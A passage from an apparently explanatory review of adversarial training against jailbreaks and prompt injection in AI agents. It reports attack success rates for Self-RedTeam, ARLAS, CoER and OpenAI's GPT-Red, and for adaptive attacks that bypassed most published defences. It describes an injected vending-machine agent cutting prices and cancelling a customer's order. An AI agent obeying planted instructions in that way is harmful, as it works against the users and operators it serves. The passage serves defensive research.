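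*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Early versions that faced a single agent often used only a narrow class of attacks. Training against many agents with different strengths worked better, because the adversary had to look for each agent's particular weakness. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* directly rewards the adversary for variety.

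### Results for chat models

Liu and colleagues applied Self-RedTeam to models that already had ordinary safety training, and the table shows rates before and after. The fixed prompts are disguised harmful requests, and the adaptive attacker is X-Teaming, in which other language models plan and revise an attack over several turns.

| Model | Attack success, fixed prompts | Attack success, adaptive attacker | Disguised harmless requests answered |
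|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87% → 54% | 88% → 62% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% → 49% | 88% → 80% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% → 37% | 76% → 66% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 21% | – | 98% → 94% |

The models improved much more against fixed prompts than against X-Teaming, an automated attack that still succeeded most of the time. Two other automated attacks succeeded 13% to 51% less often.

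The best comparison for Self-RedTeam is a model trained on a fixed set of attacks with the same additional data. For the 14B model, attacks using the fixed prompts succeeded 51% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37% after Self-RedTeam. On another set of jailbreaks, attack success was about 10% for both methods, so a learning adversary helped in some tests but not all.

Training on the game alone also made models worse at ordinary conversation. The 14B model's score against GPT-4o on a test of general instructions fell from 37% to 21%. Mixing in examples of the model's own normal answers restored the score to 38%, but raised the attack success rate on the fixed prompts from 27% to 37%. The table shows results from training with these examples included.

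### Results for agents that use tools

ARLAS had mixed results. With Gemma 3 12B, the strongest adversary extracted private details in 55% of episodes before training and 37% after. When it wasn't under attack, the trained agent completed 56% of tasks, up from 38% before training, but an agent trained on the tasks with no adversary completed 59%. With Qwen3 14B, the agent leaked information to the strongest adversary more often after training, in 17% of episodes instead of 12%.

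On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions that neither model had trained on, attack success fell only from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. Gemma therefore showed little of the protection it had gained against its own adversaries, although the low starting rates left little room for improvement.

AdvSim2Real measures how often a small agent, Qwen3.5 4B, completes form-filling tasks. With competitive training, its completion rate rose from 74.9% to 81.3% without an attack, from 48.1% to 57.5% against the adversaries from training, and from 23.0% to 30.7% against Kimi-K3, a frontier model that had no part in training. The agent improved against this unfamiliar attacker but still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Kimi-K3 was far more damaging than the training adversaries, which suggests that those adversaries were weak.

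Much of the improvement may have come from better general ability. After practising on new tasks with no attacks, the agent completed about 54% of tasks against the learned adversaries. But skipping that practice lowered the final result under attack by only 0.4 points. The adversarial stage also included ordinary tasks, and the two kinds of training apparently have overlapping benefits. All the attacks took place in the simulator, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether each task was still possible after the injection.

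CoER reports the largest improvement. The researchers first trained its agent, Qwen3.5 9B, jointly with an adversary. They then had two stronger models perform tasks while the learned adversaries attacked them, and trained the agent to imitate only the episodes that ended safely and successfully. The table compares two attackers, one with the same frozen weights for every agent and one based on GPT-5.4.

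| Training | Success of common attacker | Success of GPT-5.4 attacker | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 37.4% | 77.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 31.0% | – | 75.6% |
| Joint training | 25.8% | 15.8% | 79.2% |
| Joint training, then imitation | 0.2% | 14.1% | 80.5% |

Imitation nearly eliminated successful attacks by the common attacker but made little difference against GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 tests also used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, 0.2% is clearly not a general measure of how often attacks succeed.

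A further comparison separates the effects of imitation and joint training. An agent that imitated episodes collected under fixed attacks, without ever training jointly, fell for 15.0% of the common attacker's attempts, which is better than joint training achieved alone. Imitating episodes collected under the learned adversaries instead lowered this to 6.0%, and starting from the jointly trained agent lowered it further to 0.25%. Joint training therefore helped both by preparing the agent and by supplying hard examples, but the agent also needed to see good responses. GLM-5.2, one of the models it imitated, fell for only 0.4% of the attacks.

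### How OpenAI trains deployed agents

In 2025, OpenAI described how it trained the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas against an adversary. It trained the adversary by reinforcement learning and let it test each prompt injection in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returned the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then retrained the agent, concentrating on attacks that had worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. The account gives no success rates and describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

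*GPT-Red* describes a later system in far more detail. The adversary started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. It could usually edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it received no reward for attacks that broke the rules. In a real-world test, it got the AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an item's price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell at that price and cancel another customer's order.

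OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had been trained competitively, but not alongside GPT-5.6, so this step is closer to adversarial training. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in under 4% of attempts, and none of the competition's human-written attacks worked. On harder tests, with strong attacks and whole types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

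Successive GPT models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained some agents against an adversary that kept learning and others against frozen adversaries, including one that could query the agent and refine its attacks. The agents that faced the learning adversary improved fastest and were the most robust on tests they hadn't trained on.

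### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Low reported attack success rates have often been misleading in this field. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack to suit each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning or automated search, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

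| Type of defence | Defences | Result of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% success |
| Training on prepared attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% success, except PIGuard (71%) |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

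None of these defences trains an agent and an adversary together by reinforcement learning. Data Sentinel comes closest, because it tunes a detector against worst-case injections. RPO searches for a protective prompt that works against generated attacks, but doesn't train the model.

If anything, the study therefore supports the reason for using competitive training, and it is not evidence that such training fails. Meta SecAlign, which was trained on attacks prepared in advance, let through 2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo and 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it searched for.

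Even these automated attacks missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded against all of them.

### New attackers against a finished agent

Few of the studies of joint training froze the agent and then trained a new adversary against it. ARLAS tested its agents against adversaries from its own training and from rival methods. X-Teaming and Kimi-K3 adapted their attacks to the agent they were attacking, but they weren't trained against it. GPT-Red learned by attacking models up to GPT-5.5, and the main results for GPT-5.6 don't include an adversary trained further against that model.

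CoER comes closest to meeting the standard. Zhang and colleagues froze the finished agent and continued training one of its earlier adversaries against it. That adversary's success rate peaked at 0.59%, counting only episodes in which an injection reached the agent. This is the most encouraging result here, because the same kind of test repeatedly exposed new weaknesses in Go-playing agents.

But the adversary had learned alongside an earlier version of the agent and came from the same base model, so it was neither new nor independent. The researchers acknowledge that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses this one missed. An adversary that fails more than 99% of the time also has very few successes to learn from, which is why the Go attackers began training against weaker versions of KataGo.

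The success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. When four of CoER's earlier adversaries made two attempts each, at least one of the eight attempts worked in 5.0% of cases, compared with 0.25% for a single attempt. An attacker who plants instructions across many websites can make far more than eight attempts.
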